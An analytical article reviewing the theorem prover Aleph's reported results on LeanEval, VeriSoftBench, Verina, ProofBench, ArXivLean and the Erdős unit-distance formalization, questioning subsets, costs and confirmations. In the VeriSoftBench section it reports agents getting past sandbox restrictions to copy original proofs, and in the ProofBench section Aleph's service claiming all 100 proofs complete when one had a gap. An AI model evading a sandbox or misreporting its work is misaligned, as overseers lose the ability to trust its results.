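By 1 June, Seed Prover had overtaken Aleph. It had solved 45 of 112 problems, and Aleph was second with 43. The benchmark had doubled in size since 20 May, so Aleph's share fell from 49% to 38% even though it solved 16 more problems in that time.

The top three had solved almost the same problems. All of Aristotle's 38 were among Aleph's 43, and all of Aleph's were among Seed Prover's 45. The two that Seed Prover had solved and Aleph had not were the Liouville–Arnold theorem, about especially regular mechanical systems, and the Rokhlin lemma, about processes that repeat the same step indefinitely. A gap of two problems is too small to show that one prover is better, especially since both companies were still submitting solutions that day.

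In the copy of the leaderboard from late November, Axiom Prover, the system that had attempted the 2025 Putnam competition under exam conditions, is first with 264 of 304 problems. Humanfia, whose system had also completed PutnamBench, is second with 262. Aleph is therefore third or lower, with at most 262. Neither Axiom Prover nor Humanfia was on the leaderboard on 1 June, at least under those names.

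Axiom Prover's solutions include several problems that none of the top three in June had solved. One is Milnor's theorem that there is a seven-dimensional shape with the same topology as a sphere but a different notion of smoothness. Its list on lean-eval also includes the Hopf problem, which is whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure. The question had been open for decades, so it is an exception to the preference for known theorems, unless someone had settled it before it was added to the benchmark.

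The figures on the November page already appeared in a copy from 2 September, so the best score rose from 40% of 112 problems to 87% of 304 in about three months, not six. The November page is labeled "legacy", and the new submission server opened on 2 September, so the page is probably an archive of results from the old GitHub form, with newer results on a separate leaderboard. This isn't certain, because the old form stayed open as a fallback for at least four more weeks.

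The current version of LeanEval also has a category for software verification. In June, only one of the 112 problems was clearly about a program, a short piece of code that calculates the fewest changes needed to put a list of numbers into a certain kind of order. The organizers can now define and freeze named sets of problems, which would let them compare provers on the same problems even as the full benchmark grows.

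### What the ranking leaves open

Entrants choose whether to take part and which problems to submit. The leaderboard counts accepted solutions, so a missing solution can mean that a system failed or that nobody tried. In June, six general-purpose models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a score of zero. The only recorded solution for each was a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, all from the same user on 1 May, so these were probably test submissions. Claude Opus 4.7 had 17 solved problems under one label and one under another. Aleph's first place in May showed that it was ahead of the systems that had entered by then, which did not include the two that later led.

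Logical Intelligence labels Aleph's LeanEval result "Fully Autonomous". Its 1 June notes use similar wording for 35 of the 43 solutions but describe some human involvement in the other eight. Most of it was minor. Staff copied earlier Aleph proofs into new ones, replaced the two uses of `native_decide`, and changed one line because Aleph did not yet support the newest version of Lean.

The help with Brouwer's theorem was more important, because choosing a workable route is a large part of proving a hard theorem. Aleph then used Brouwer's theorem to prove two more general fixed-point theorems, by Schauder and Kakutani, and used Schauder's to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Four of Aleph's 43 solutions therefore depended on the staff's advice. Without those four, Aleph would have had 39, still one more than Aristotle. Aristotle's proofs of the same theorems also overlap,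 since most of its proof of Brouwer's theorem came from its work on Nash equilibria. Counting all four as separate successes exaggerates the difference between a prover that has managed to prove one of them and a prover that hasn't.

Other entrants relied much more on people or revealed less. One, who described themselves as neither a mathematician nor a software engineer, used Google's coding tool Antigravity to produce a proof of more than 7,000 lines, switching between several models and mostly offering encouragement. ByteDance wrote only one line in its notes about how Seed Prover worked, stating that it ran automatically, and the fourth-place entrant was listed only as "Stealth Model". According to lean-eval, most of Aristotle's proofs were public on 1 June, but the page linked to none of Aleph's or Seed Prover's. The comparator can check that a private proof is correct, but outsiders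 can't check how much a person contributed to it.

Cost is also missing. Logical Intelligence published detailed spending figures for PutnamBench, but the notes on its LeanEval solutions don't include how much money or time the solutions took, so the cost of Aleph's proof of Brouwer's theorem, for example, is unknown. A customer might be better off with a lower-scoring system if it solved its problems far more cheaply.

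The problems can also get easier. Proofs may now import certain libraries besides Mathlib, including one on the classification of finite simple groups. Every known proof of Schreier's conjecture, which lean-eval had listed among its problems in June, depends on that classification, so a solver who can import it has far less to prove than one who had to start from Mathlib in May. Some theorems also had formal proofs elsewhere. Brouwer's theorem already had one in Lean outside Mathlib, so a prover with internet access could have copied from it or adapted it.

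Finally, the organizers' choice of problems put Aristotle at a disadvantage. According to the leaderboard's introduction, the organizer who wrote it usually dropped a proposed problem as too easy if a single query to Aristotle solved it. Suppose Aristotle and another prover can each solve 60 of 100 proposed problems in one attempt, and 45 of those are the same. Dropping Aristotle's 60 leaves 40 problems. The other prover can solve 15 of them in one attempt and Aristotle none, although they did equally well on the original 100. With more attempts, Aristotle could still solve some of the problems that were kept, as its score of 38 shows. But the selection makes Aleph's three-problem lead over Aristotle on 20 May weak evidence that Aleph was the better prover.

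## VeriSoftBench and Verina: proofs about software

The other two benchmarks in the May announcement are about programs. VeriSoftBench takes its tasks from existing software-verification projects, where one proof can depend on definitions in many files. Verina consists of short, self-contained programs, each with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, but on only 100 of the 500 tasks, and those 100 are easier than the full set. Its 100% on Verina very likely includes at least one task that no prover could solve as written, because the program doesn't meet its specification.

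### A VeriSoftBench task

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 public Lean projects, including compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and tools for verifying other programs. The researchers removed each theorem's proof but kept the surrounding project, so a prover has to write a new proof that works within it. They skipped theorems that Lean's standard automatic tactics could prove alone, and chose the 500 to cover a range of proof lengths and numbers of dependencies.

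One example on the VeriSoftBench project site comes from a Lean version of a course on compiler verification. The course uses a small programming language and defines in two ways what it means to run a program. `cexec` relates a program directly to its final result, while `red` describes a single step. The theorem is that whenever the first definition gives a result, the second can reach it too. This version is equivalent to the original:

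```lean
theorem cexec_to_reds (c : com) (start finish : store)
    (h : cexec start c finish) :
    star red (c, start) (.SKIP, finish) := by
  sorry
```

Here `c` is a program, and a `store` records the value of every variable. `star red` means any number of single steps, and `.SKIP` is a program with nothing left to do. Suppose the program is `x := 1; y := x + 1` and both variables start at 0. Under `cexec`, it ends with x = 1 and y = 2. Under `red`, the first step sets x to 1, the second moves on to the next command, and the third sets y to 2.

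None of these names is in Mathlib. To use `red`, a prover has to know its rules, which refer to the project's definitions of commands, stores and arithmetic expressions. `star` and the lemmas about it come from another file. The natural proof also needs a lemma that a command can take the same steps when another command is waiting to run after it. By the site's count, a task depends directly or indirectly on 68 definitions and lemmas on average, and on 480 at most. Xin and colleagues counted an average of 38 from other files in the same project, compared with three project definitions for Verina and none for PutnamBench.

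### Context and baseline scores

A language model has to read the relevant parts of a project before writing a proof, so Xin and colleagues tested two ways of supplying them. Both include the definitions that come before the theorem in its file but leave out that file's lemmas.

The curated context adds the definitions and lemmas (without their proofs) from other files that the original proof uses, along with any further definitions these depend on. Selecting this context requires a finished proof, so nobody could supply it for a new theorem. It is meant to measure how well a model uses the right material once it has it.

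The full-repository context adds the definitions and lemmas from the whole project, again without the proofs. If this is too long for the model, the curated material goes in first and other parts of the project fill the remaining space. The model therefore always has what it needs from other files, but has to find it among a lot of irrelevant material.

The general models could write eight candidate proofs for each task and repair each failed one up to three times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematical proofs in Lean, had eight attempts and no repairs.

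| Model | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers' first finding is that training on mathematics transfers poorly to this kind of work, as the last row suggests. They did not isolate the reason, but unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependencies and the small number of attempts may all have contributed.

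They also found that tasks are harder when their dependencies form long chains, in which each definition relies on the next. With the full repository, the rank correlation between the length of the longest chain and Gemini's success was −0.36, where −1 would mean success always falls as chains get longer. The number of project definitions and lemmas that a proof uses directly had a weaker correlation with success, −0.18. The paper also reports success rates of 32.6% for chains of up to three, 23.5% for four to six and 15.6% for seven or more. These are all below Gemini's overall score of 34.8%, so they must come from a different set of results, but they show the same downward trend.

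The third finding is that curated context helps, but Gemini still failed on 59% of the tasks when it had everything the original proof used from other files. In about half of its failures, the first error was a name that Lean didn't recognize, often because the model had invented a definition or lemma. An agent that can search the project and keep checking its work should avoid many of these errors, which may partly explain why agents later scored much higher.

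GPT-5.2, the model Aleph used for PutnamBench, solved about one task in eight at best. Logical Intelligence has not said whether Aleph used it again here. If it did, Aleph's loop probably added a great deal, but GPT-5.2's score and Aleph's come from different tasks and conditions.

### The 100 tasks behind Aleph's score

Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench-Aristotle, a subset of VeriSoftBench. Logical Intelligence compared this with scores of 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same subset. The company's charts give the number of tasks as 100 but don't mention that the full benchmark has 500.

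Xin and colleagues created the subset because Aristotle couldn't run on the main test. Aristotle works inside a compiled Lean project and needed particular library versions. They selected tasks from projects with compatible versions and edited some of the code by hand to resolve conflicts, which took so much work that they stopped at 100 tasks. They ran Aristotle themselves and, for comparison, ran Gemini on the same tasks.

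Compatibility is a reasonable basis for a comparison with Aristotle, but it produced an unusual sample in which 69 of the 100 tasks involve cryptography. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that the tasks come from 11 of the 23 projects, with 47 from clean alone. Clean is a language for describing the calculations used in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The other cryptography tasks are 17 from VCV-io, which is about cryptographic protocols, and five from ArkLib.

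The subset also leaves out most of the hardest material. ArkLib and lean-mlir, a compiler project, are by far the largest of the 23 repositories and supply 119 of the 500 tasks, but only five of those 119 are in the subset. With full-repository context, Gemini solved 10.9% of the 119 and 43.7% of the other tasks.

The prover also gets more help, because Xin and colleagues left visible the lemmas that come before the theorem in its own file, including any that the original proof uses. Removing them would have broken the compiled projects. In the compiler example, a prover could use the helper lemma if it was already in the file. Under the standard conditions, without these lemmas, Gemini's score on the subset fell from 65% to 41%, and its score on all 500 tasks was 34.8%. The choice of tasks thus accounts for about six points of the difference between 65% and 34.8%, and the extra lemmas for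 24.

Much less is known about how Aleph was tested. Its result is on the benchmark's leaderboard, but Lwin lists the conditions as unknown. Logical Intelligence presumably ran Aleph itself, but it has not published the budget, the number of attempts or the files Aleph could read. Aleph normally receives a whole Lean project, so it probably had the same extra lemmas as Aristotle. The benchmark's team may have checked the proofs, since Lwin thanks Chen, one of the benchmark's creators, for helping to verify and review a later entry. The company's product page labels the result "Fully Autonomous" without further explanation.

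Aleph's lead of 25 tasks over Aristotle is too large to be luck. But it could come from a larger budget or a newer language model as well as a better design, especially since Xin and colleagues had published their paper by February 2026, three months before Aleph's announcement.

Aleph may also have had an advantage that is harder to assess. It had already contributed proofs to ArkLib, so its developers knew at least one of the projects well. This could have affected at most five tasks, and Aleph would still have solved at least 89 without them.

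The second possibility is that Aleph looked up the original proofs. This is a bigger concern than for PutnamBench, because all the original proofs are in public repositories. Lwin reports that some agents got past restrictions in earlier tests and submitted proofs almost identical to the originals. In a later test of another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, Lwin's sandbox blocked 425 requests to code-hosting sites, from 26 of the 86 tasks with complete records. There is no evidence that Aleph copied proofs. Its six failures are weak evidence that it did not, since an agent that freely copied the originals should have solved nearly everything.

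### Later scores on the same 100 tasks

By October 2026, ordinary coding agents had matched or passed Aleph's score. Lwin tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both without special tools for Lean proofs and with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, a framework that adds Lean search tools and has a second model session review each proof. The framework comes from Astrio Labs, where Lwin works, and is the "Forall" that had also solved all 672 PutnamBench problems.

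The table shows selected results. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does, and the last column leaves out proofs that depend on axioms outside Lean's usual three.

| System | Model and effort | Solved | Total cost | Solved with standard axioms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Not published | 94 | Not published | Not published |
| Aristotle | Its own | 69 | Not published | Not published |
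| Xin and colleagues' repair loop | Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | Not published | Not published |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 | $69 | 82 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 97 | $68 | 86 |
| Claude Code | Fable 5, low | 96 | $157 | 89 |
| Claude Code | Opus 5, very high | 100 | $135 | 89 |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 100 | $62 | 88 |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Claude Code | Opus 5, very high | 100 | $111 | 96 |

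These agents' results show how quickly the subset stopped distinguishing between the best systems. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved every task for an average of $1.35. The agents used newer models than any available to Aleph in May, so the results don't show that Aleph's first place was undeserved at the time.

The software around a model can still make a large difference. FORALL-LEAN-AGENT solved 100 tasks when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, but only 70 when it ran the same model at the same effort through OpenCode, another coding agent. This somewhat supports Logical Intelligence's emphasis on orchestration, although it doesn't show that splitting a goal into lemmas is what helps. Lwin ran each configuration only once, and the attempt limits differed. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment exactly because Astrio has not released its framework.

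The last column of the table reflects a problem with the benchmark. Xin and colleagues intended to include only theorems whose original proofs were complete, including every lemma they relied on. Lwin found six tasks in the subset where a proof can depend on a project lemma that contains `sorry`, and six more where it can depend on axioms that assume Lean's compiler is correct. The benchmark accepts such proofs because the gaps were already in the project. The strict scores vary because some provers found proofs that avoid the incomplete lemmas.

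Logical Intelligence hasn't published a strict score for Aleph. If Aleph solved all 12 of these tasks using the flawed lemmas and added no unusual axioms, its strict score would be 82. A developer who needs a complete guarantee would have to finish the remaining lemmas before relying on those proofs.

No published score for Aleph covers all 500 tasks. Lwin did not test the full benchmark either, and changes in Lean make it hard to run. *VeriBase* (2026), a November paper about building theorem libraries for software verification, kept only 283 of the 500 tasks after moving them to a common Lean version. Scores on those 283 would not be comparable with Aleph's 94%.

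### Verina's three tasks

Verina uses smaller programs but tests more of the process of producing verified software. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming problems, 108 from earlier sets of verified programs and 81 from students' coursework. Each problem has a description in English, a correct program, a specification and a set of tests. The median program is nine lines long, and the longest is 38.

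One problem in the paper is to remove the number at a given position from a list. Positions start at 0, so removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. In slightly simplified form, the Lean version looks like this:

```lean
def removeAt (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  a.eraseIdx! k

def Pre (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  k < a.size

def Post (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) (r : Array Int) : Prop :=
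  r.size = a.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → r[i]! = a[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, k ≤ i → i < r.size → r[i]! = a[i + 1]!)

theorem removeAt_correct (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) (h : Pre a k) :
    Post a k (removeAt a k) := by
  sorry
```

`removeAt` is the program. Its specification has a precondition `Pre` on the inputs, which requires the position to exist, and a postcondition `Post` on the result `r`. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter than the original, to match it before position `k`, and to have every later element moved one place to the left. The theorem states that the program meets the postcondition whenever the inputs meet the precondition.

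From these parts, Ye and colleagues made three tasks:

- **Writing code.** The model gets the description and sometimes the specification, and writes the program. Its program has to give the right output on every test.
- **Writing a specification.** The model gets the description and sometimes the program, and writes the precondition and postcondition. An automatic checker compares them with the reference versions.
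- **Writing a proof.** The model gets the description, the program and the specification, and proves the theorem. Lean checks the proof.

Scoring a specification is the hardest part, because two correct specifications can look completely different. The checker tests whether the new specification is sound, so that it accepts only correct programs, and complete, so that it accepts all of them. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's versions. For every input x and output y, the conditions are:

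| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) implies P′(x) | P′(x) implies P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y) |

If a model writes the precondition `k < a.size - 1` for the example, that condition is unsound because it leaves out the last position, so a program that fails there would still count as correct. The precondition `k < a.size + 1` is incomplete because it allows position 5 in a list of five elements, where there is nothing to remove, and so rejects correct programs that fail there. A postcondition that specifies only the length would be complete but unsound, since it would accept [2, 2, 4, 5] as the answer to the earlier example.

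The checker first uses a language-model prover to try to prove each condition. If that fails, it searches for a counterexample among the problem's tests and some automatically generated values. A condition that passes the tests but has no proof counts as probably true. In a few cases the checker can't decide, so the paper reports a range instead of a single score.

In the original evaluation, OpenAI's o3 was the best of ten general models. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, and valid proofs for 4.9%. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 11.2% in one attempt, and the best result with repeated repairs was 20.1%. Ye and colleagues also tested the three tasks together. Each model had to write a program and a specification, then prove that its program met the reference specification. The best score on this combined test was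 3.2%.

### What the 100% measures

Logical Intelligence hasn't stated which Verina task Aleph's score is for. In its charts, the company calls Verina a "formal verification benchmark" and compares Aleph's 100% with Aristotle's 96.8%. Aristotle's figure is for the third task, in which the program and specification are given, so Aleph's almost certainly is too. In that case, neither VeriSoftBench nor Verina tested whether Aleph can write a program, although the company presented both results as progress toward verified code generation.

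Aristotle's 96.8% also includes disproofs. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 theorems (84.7%) and showed that 23 others were false, for a total of 183 (96.8%). Shanker (2025) gave the same breakdown in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, which announced the result on the Lean community's chat server on 3 December 2025.

One of the false theorems is about a program that finds the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. The numbers 4 and 1 both appear twice, and the specification requires 4 to come first in the answer because it appears first in the list. The program doesn't always follow that rule. Harmonic describes this as a bug in the program in one place and as a faulty specification in another. The disproof alone shows only that the program and specification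 disagree, not which one is wrong.

Such errors remained even though at least two of Verina's creators had reviewed each problem and every program had passed its tests. The creators had written proofs for only 46 of the 189 problems. For the other 143, they relied on tests and inspection to check that the program met its specification, and these can miss a rare case like a tie.

Finding a false theorem is useful, so it makes sense to give a prover credit for it. But if Aleph was tested on the same version of Verina as Aristotle, the 23 disproofs mean it could have proved at most 166 theorems, or 87.8%. The rest of its 100% score would have to come from disproofs, or from theorems that it or the company had corrected, as happened on PutnamBench.

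Aleph may have been run on a later version of the benchmark with fewer errors. *Eureka* reports proofs of 188 of the 189 theorems in November 2026 and a disproof of the last one, which lacks a necessary precondition. Eureka could not have proved 188 if 23 of the theorems had still been false, so someone had probably corrected most of those 23 by then. It isn't clear whether that happened before or after Aleph's run in the spring. On the later version, Aleph could have proved 188 theorems, but at least one of its 189 successes must have been a disproof or a correction. *Eureka* lists Aleph's 100% with a note that the split between proofs and refutations is unreported.

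Aleph's margin over Aristotle was therefore at most six tasks, if both ran on the same version of the benchmark and the company counted the same way. The two percentages would not be directly comparable if only one agent ran on a corrected version.

### The authors' confirmation

Logical Intelligence is the only source for the claim that Aleph's Verina score was confirmed. The company wrote in its 14 May post that the benchmark's authors had independently confirmed both the result and Aleph's first place. It repeated in its 20 May post and the press release that the authors had confirmed the result. Neither the posts nor the press release names an author or links to a statement, and Ye and colleagues don't appear to have published one.

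The claim is plausible. Lean can check 189 short proofs quickly, so the authors could easily have checked them if the company sent them the files. But "confirmed" could mean that they reran every proof, or only that they agreed with the company's count. They would also have had to decide whether disproofs and corrected theorems should count, and the company hasn't said what they decided. Their confirmation that Aleph ranked first is even weaker evidence, because they could compare it only with results they knew about.

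Publishing the 189 Lean files would settle most of this, because anyone could then count the proofs and disproofs, compare the theorems with the official ones, and check for extra axioms.

### Later scores on Verina

At least two other systems have since resolved every Verina task. EasyProver, an agent that uses Claude Fable 5, also reached 100% counting disproofs, according to *Eureka*. The paper's own system, Eureka, used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, without special training. It proved 89.4% of the theorems on the first attempt and 99.5% after restarting the failures from saved work. It cost under six cents per task on average, or about $11 for the whole benchmark.

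Models without an agent's cycle of checking and revision have done much worse on the same task. *Eureka* cites results of 10.6% to 19.6% for general models with up to 128 attempts per theorem, including 16.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Goedel-Code-Prover, which was trained to break down proofs about code, reached 68.8%. All four agents in the comparison, including Aristotle and Aleph, proved or resolved at least 84.7%. A capable model seems to need only repeated feedback from Lean to solve nearly all of Verina, so a full score reveals little about Aleph's design, as with PutnamBench.

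Aleph's 100% on Verina is for proofs about programs that already exist. Researchers also use Verina's problems for harder tasks, and scores on those tasks can't be compared with Aleph's. *VeriBase* requires an agent to write both the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) cites an earlier result of 25.4% on Verina's problems. That result comes from the Vericoding benchmark, which tests whether models can write verified programs, and it counts a problem as solved if any of nine language models succeeded.

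## How Aleph did on tests outside the four

As far as is known, Logical Intelligence itself ran Aleph on all four benchmarks in the May announcement. Vals AI, which tests AI models, has since run Aleph on its own benchmark. Aleph solved every problem, but so did three general language models, at much lower cost.

### ProofBench

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) contains 200 theorems at the graduate or advanced undergraduate level, from sources such as textbooks and qualifying exams. Lean experts wrote the formal statements, which then went through a second review. Half of the problems are public, and the leaderboard uses the other 100, which are private.

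One published problem is to show that a bounded continuous function can tend to zero so slowly that, for every p > 0, the area under its pth power is infinite. The function 1/log(x + 2) works. Any fixed power of log(x + 2) grows more slowly than x, so the pth power of the function is eventually larger than 1/x, and the area under 1/x is infinite. This argument is short, but the published Lean proof takes 66 lines.

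Language models get up to 40 turns per problem, in which they can search Mathlib and test Lean code, and then submit one proof. They have no internet access. Aleph runs on Logical Intelligence's servers, so Vals AI sent it the problems through the company's API with web search turned off. It then recompiled every proof against the original statement and checked the axioms. The leaderboard of 29 October 2026 includes these results:

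| System | Solved (of 100) | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph | 100 | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | $1.79 | 9 min 51 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 | $0.47 | 8 min 16 s |
| Aristotle | 86 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
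| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | $1.44 | 8 min 40 s |

Aleph needed two runs to reach 100. In the first, Vals AI used the limits in the company's own scripts, $75 and 90 minutes per problem, and Aleph solved 99. Logical Intelligence then said it had meant to set higher limits and asked for another run with $500 and 24 hours per problem. Vals AI agreed, although it ran every other system only once. The additional problem Aleph solved is an exercise in algebraic geometry, and its proof cost $113. Aleph had also failed this problem in three extra attempts at the lower limit, so it probably succeeded because of the larger budget. With its first score, Aleph would now share fourth place with four language models.

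The first run also shows why customers should recheck Aleph's output. Aleph's service reported that it had proved all 100 theorems, but the proof of the geometry exercise still had a gap.

Aleph's rank when Vals AI first listed it is less clear. Vals AI wrote that Aristotle and Aleph had proved the geometry exercise but no language model had. That can't still be true, because three language models now have perfect scores. If it was true when Vals AI added Aleph's result, Aleph was alone in first place for a time.

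ProofBench is the best evidence that Aleph is a stronger prover than Aristotle. Aleph solved 14 more problems without web search, which Vals AI could not turn off for Aristotle. Aristotle searched the web on 60 problems and solved 46 of them, and it solved all 40 of the others. The comparison is imperfect because Aristotle used a newer version of Lean and Mathlib and its budget is unknown.

Aleph could write separate lemmas and did not have the 40-turn limit, while the language models had to fit everything into one proof within 40 turns. Several low-scoring models ran out of turns without submitting anything, so their scores partly reflect whether they finished. These differences don't matter much at the top of the table, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched Aleph's score under the stricter rules, for about a seventeenth of the cost and in a third of the time. Aleph's cost is what Logical Intelligence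 billed Vals AI, and other customers might pay a different price.

### Theorems from recent papers

In its 20 May post, Logical Intelligence reported a fifth first place, on a test of theorems from recent papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post new work. It said Aleph solved 14 of the 41 problems, while Aristotle, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved seven, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved six.

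The test is ArXivLean, from MathArena, a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena makes a new edition every three months. Language models find new results with short statements and translate the statements into Lean. A researcher who knows Lean then compares each translation with the original paper and keeps only theorems whose proofs look feasible to formalize. Without that last step, models score close to zero. One theorem in the June edition is that in 12-dimensional space there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 spheres so that they all touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping.

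Using recent papers reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answer, which is a real concern with old Putnam problems. A model whose training data ends in December 2025 may have been trained on the earlier work behind a proof that first appears in March 2026, but it can't have memorized the proof. This protection fades as developers train new models on newer data, so MathArena retires old editions. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models nearly always do about equally well on editions from before and after a model's release, which suggests that memorization has had little effect so far.

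A prover with internet access could still look up the paper. MathArena now runs models without internet access, but it is unclear whether Aleph had access in May. It is also unclear who ran Aleph and how much it could spend. Logical Intelligence attributed the scores to MathArena's leaderboard, but the main results table from Dekoninck and colleagues covers only general models, so it can't be used to check the 14.

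If the figures are right, this was a much clearer lead than Aleph's one-problem margin on LeanEval that day. General models have improved a lot since. On the 53 problems of the September edition, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 (47.2%), Gemini 4 Argon 21 and GPT-6.1 Sol 19. In May, Aleph solved 34% and the best general models solved 17%. The problems were different, so these percentages don't show that Opus 5.5 has overtaken Aleph, but a lead from May is weak evidence of who is ahead now.

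### Erdős problems 124 and 481

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. In its January post, Logical Intelligence listed Erdős problems 124 and 481 among Aleph's proofs, along with a variant of a conjecture from quantum cryptography and a conjecture about binomial probabilities. For the two Erdős problems, the company gave only the numbers. It didn't say which version of each Aleph had proved, what mathematicians already knew, how much people had helped, or whether the proofs relied on unproved assumptions.

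The version matters because an Erdős problem can have several formal statements, some much easier than others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses an AI agent that attempted 353 such statements and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. According to the paper, the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven problems.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs the problems, also warns that they vary hugely in importance. Many of those AI has solved were obscure, and their solutions only slightly modified well-known techniques. He names 90, 146 and 183 as the most notable exceptions. Problems 124 and 481 aren't among them, though that alone doesn't make them trivial.

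It would also help to know how many Erdős problems Aleph attempted, since solving two out of three would be much more impressive than solving two out of 300. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce AI's successes but not its failures.

### The unit distance proof

Far more is public about Aleph's largest known proof, which concerns Erdős problem 90. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles with sides of length one and a shared side give five.

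Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives the history and the formal statement. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that for large n the number of pairs is at most

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. For any C, the term C/log log n eventually falls below δ, so the conjectured limit fails.

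Aleph translated an existing disproof into Lean rather than discovering it, and mathematicians had already checked the argument. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version that people had verified and traces its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory.

#### What Aleph's proof assumes

Aleph's proof relies on two known theorems from that earlier work without proving them. Logical Intelligence wrote that Aleph started with around 30 unproved results from the literature and reduced them to these two. Both are about groups, which can be described by a set of generators and the relations between them. Let d be the smallest number of generators a group needs, and r its number of relations (more precisely, its relation rank).

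- The Golod–Shafarevich inequality states that d² < 4r for every nontrivial finite group whose size is a power of a prime.
- Shafarevich's bound states that r is at most d plus a constant, for a particular group G built from a number field. A number field is an extension of the rational numbers, and the constant depends on which one is chosen.

The disproof combines the two theorems to show that G is infinite. It starts from a type of cubic field for which the constant is 2. If G needs six generators, the second theorem allows at most eight relations. But the first theorem would require more than 6²/4 = 9 relations if G were finite, so G must be infinite. The full argument adds more relations and so needs more generators, but it reaches the same kind of contradiction. An infinite G gives an endless sequence of larger number fields, which the proof uses to build larger and larger sets of points.

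Aleph proved in Lean that if both theorems hold, Erdős's conjecture is false. Both theorems are in textbooks, so relying on them is not a serious reason to doubt the result. But Aleph left out a very hard part of the formalization. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discussed the proof in Xena's July 2026 blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In extracts that skybrian posted in a forum thread of the same title, Buzzard wrote that the missing number theory takes more than 100 pages to prove, and that formalizing the part known as global class field theory had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025.

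#### What people contributed

Aleph had finished the formalization by 26 May, six days after OpenAI's announcement, when Michael Freedman of Logical Intelligence emailed Buzzard about it. Five outside mathematicians and three from the company then helped check that the Lean versions of the main theorem and the two assumptions were correct.

This check was essential because Lean can't detect false assumptions, and a valid proof from a false assumption can reach any conclusion. Buzzard found errors in the assumptions after Aleph's first run, and Aleph used his feedback to correct them in a second run. The company warned readers not to treat the result as evidence of fully autonomous mathematical reasoning.

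#### The 1.2-million-line proof

In its timeline for July 2026, Lean FRO's *About* mentions a 1.2-million-line proof of the same result, submitted to LeanEval. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, not Aleph, produced this proof by guiding the company's Sol model for three weeks, and he announced it on 26 June. Buzzard ran the code and found that it proved hard theorems of class field theory, so it didn't need Aleph's two assumptions. A public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, contains the model's original proof and a version essentially the same as the one submitted to LeanEval.

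Alexeev's proof is about 36 times as long as Aleph's and half the size of Mathlib, mostly because it includes the number theory that Aleph assumed. It is more complete, and LeanEval would not have accepted Aleph's conditional version. But it also took longer, and neither company has published what its proof cost, so the two proofs don't show which system is better at proving theorems.

Erdős's original 1946 conjecture also has an easier disproof, a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge that doesn't use class field theory. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a Lean version that uses only the standard axioms. Alpöge's argument shows that the number of pairs can exceed Erdős's limit for every C, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but not that it can reach n^(1 + δ) for a fixed δ.

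### Two newer tests without Aleph

Two recent benchmarks give a better idea of what is still difficult for provers, but neither has published results for Aleph.

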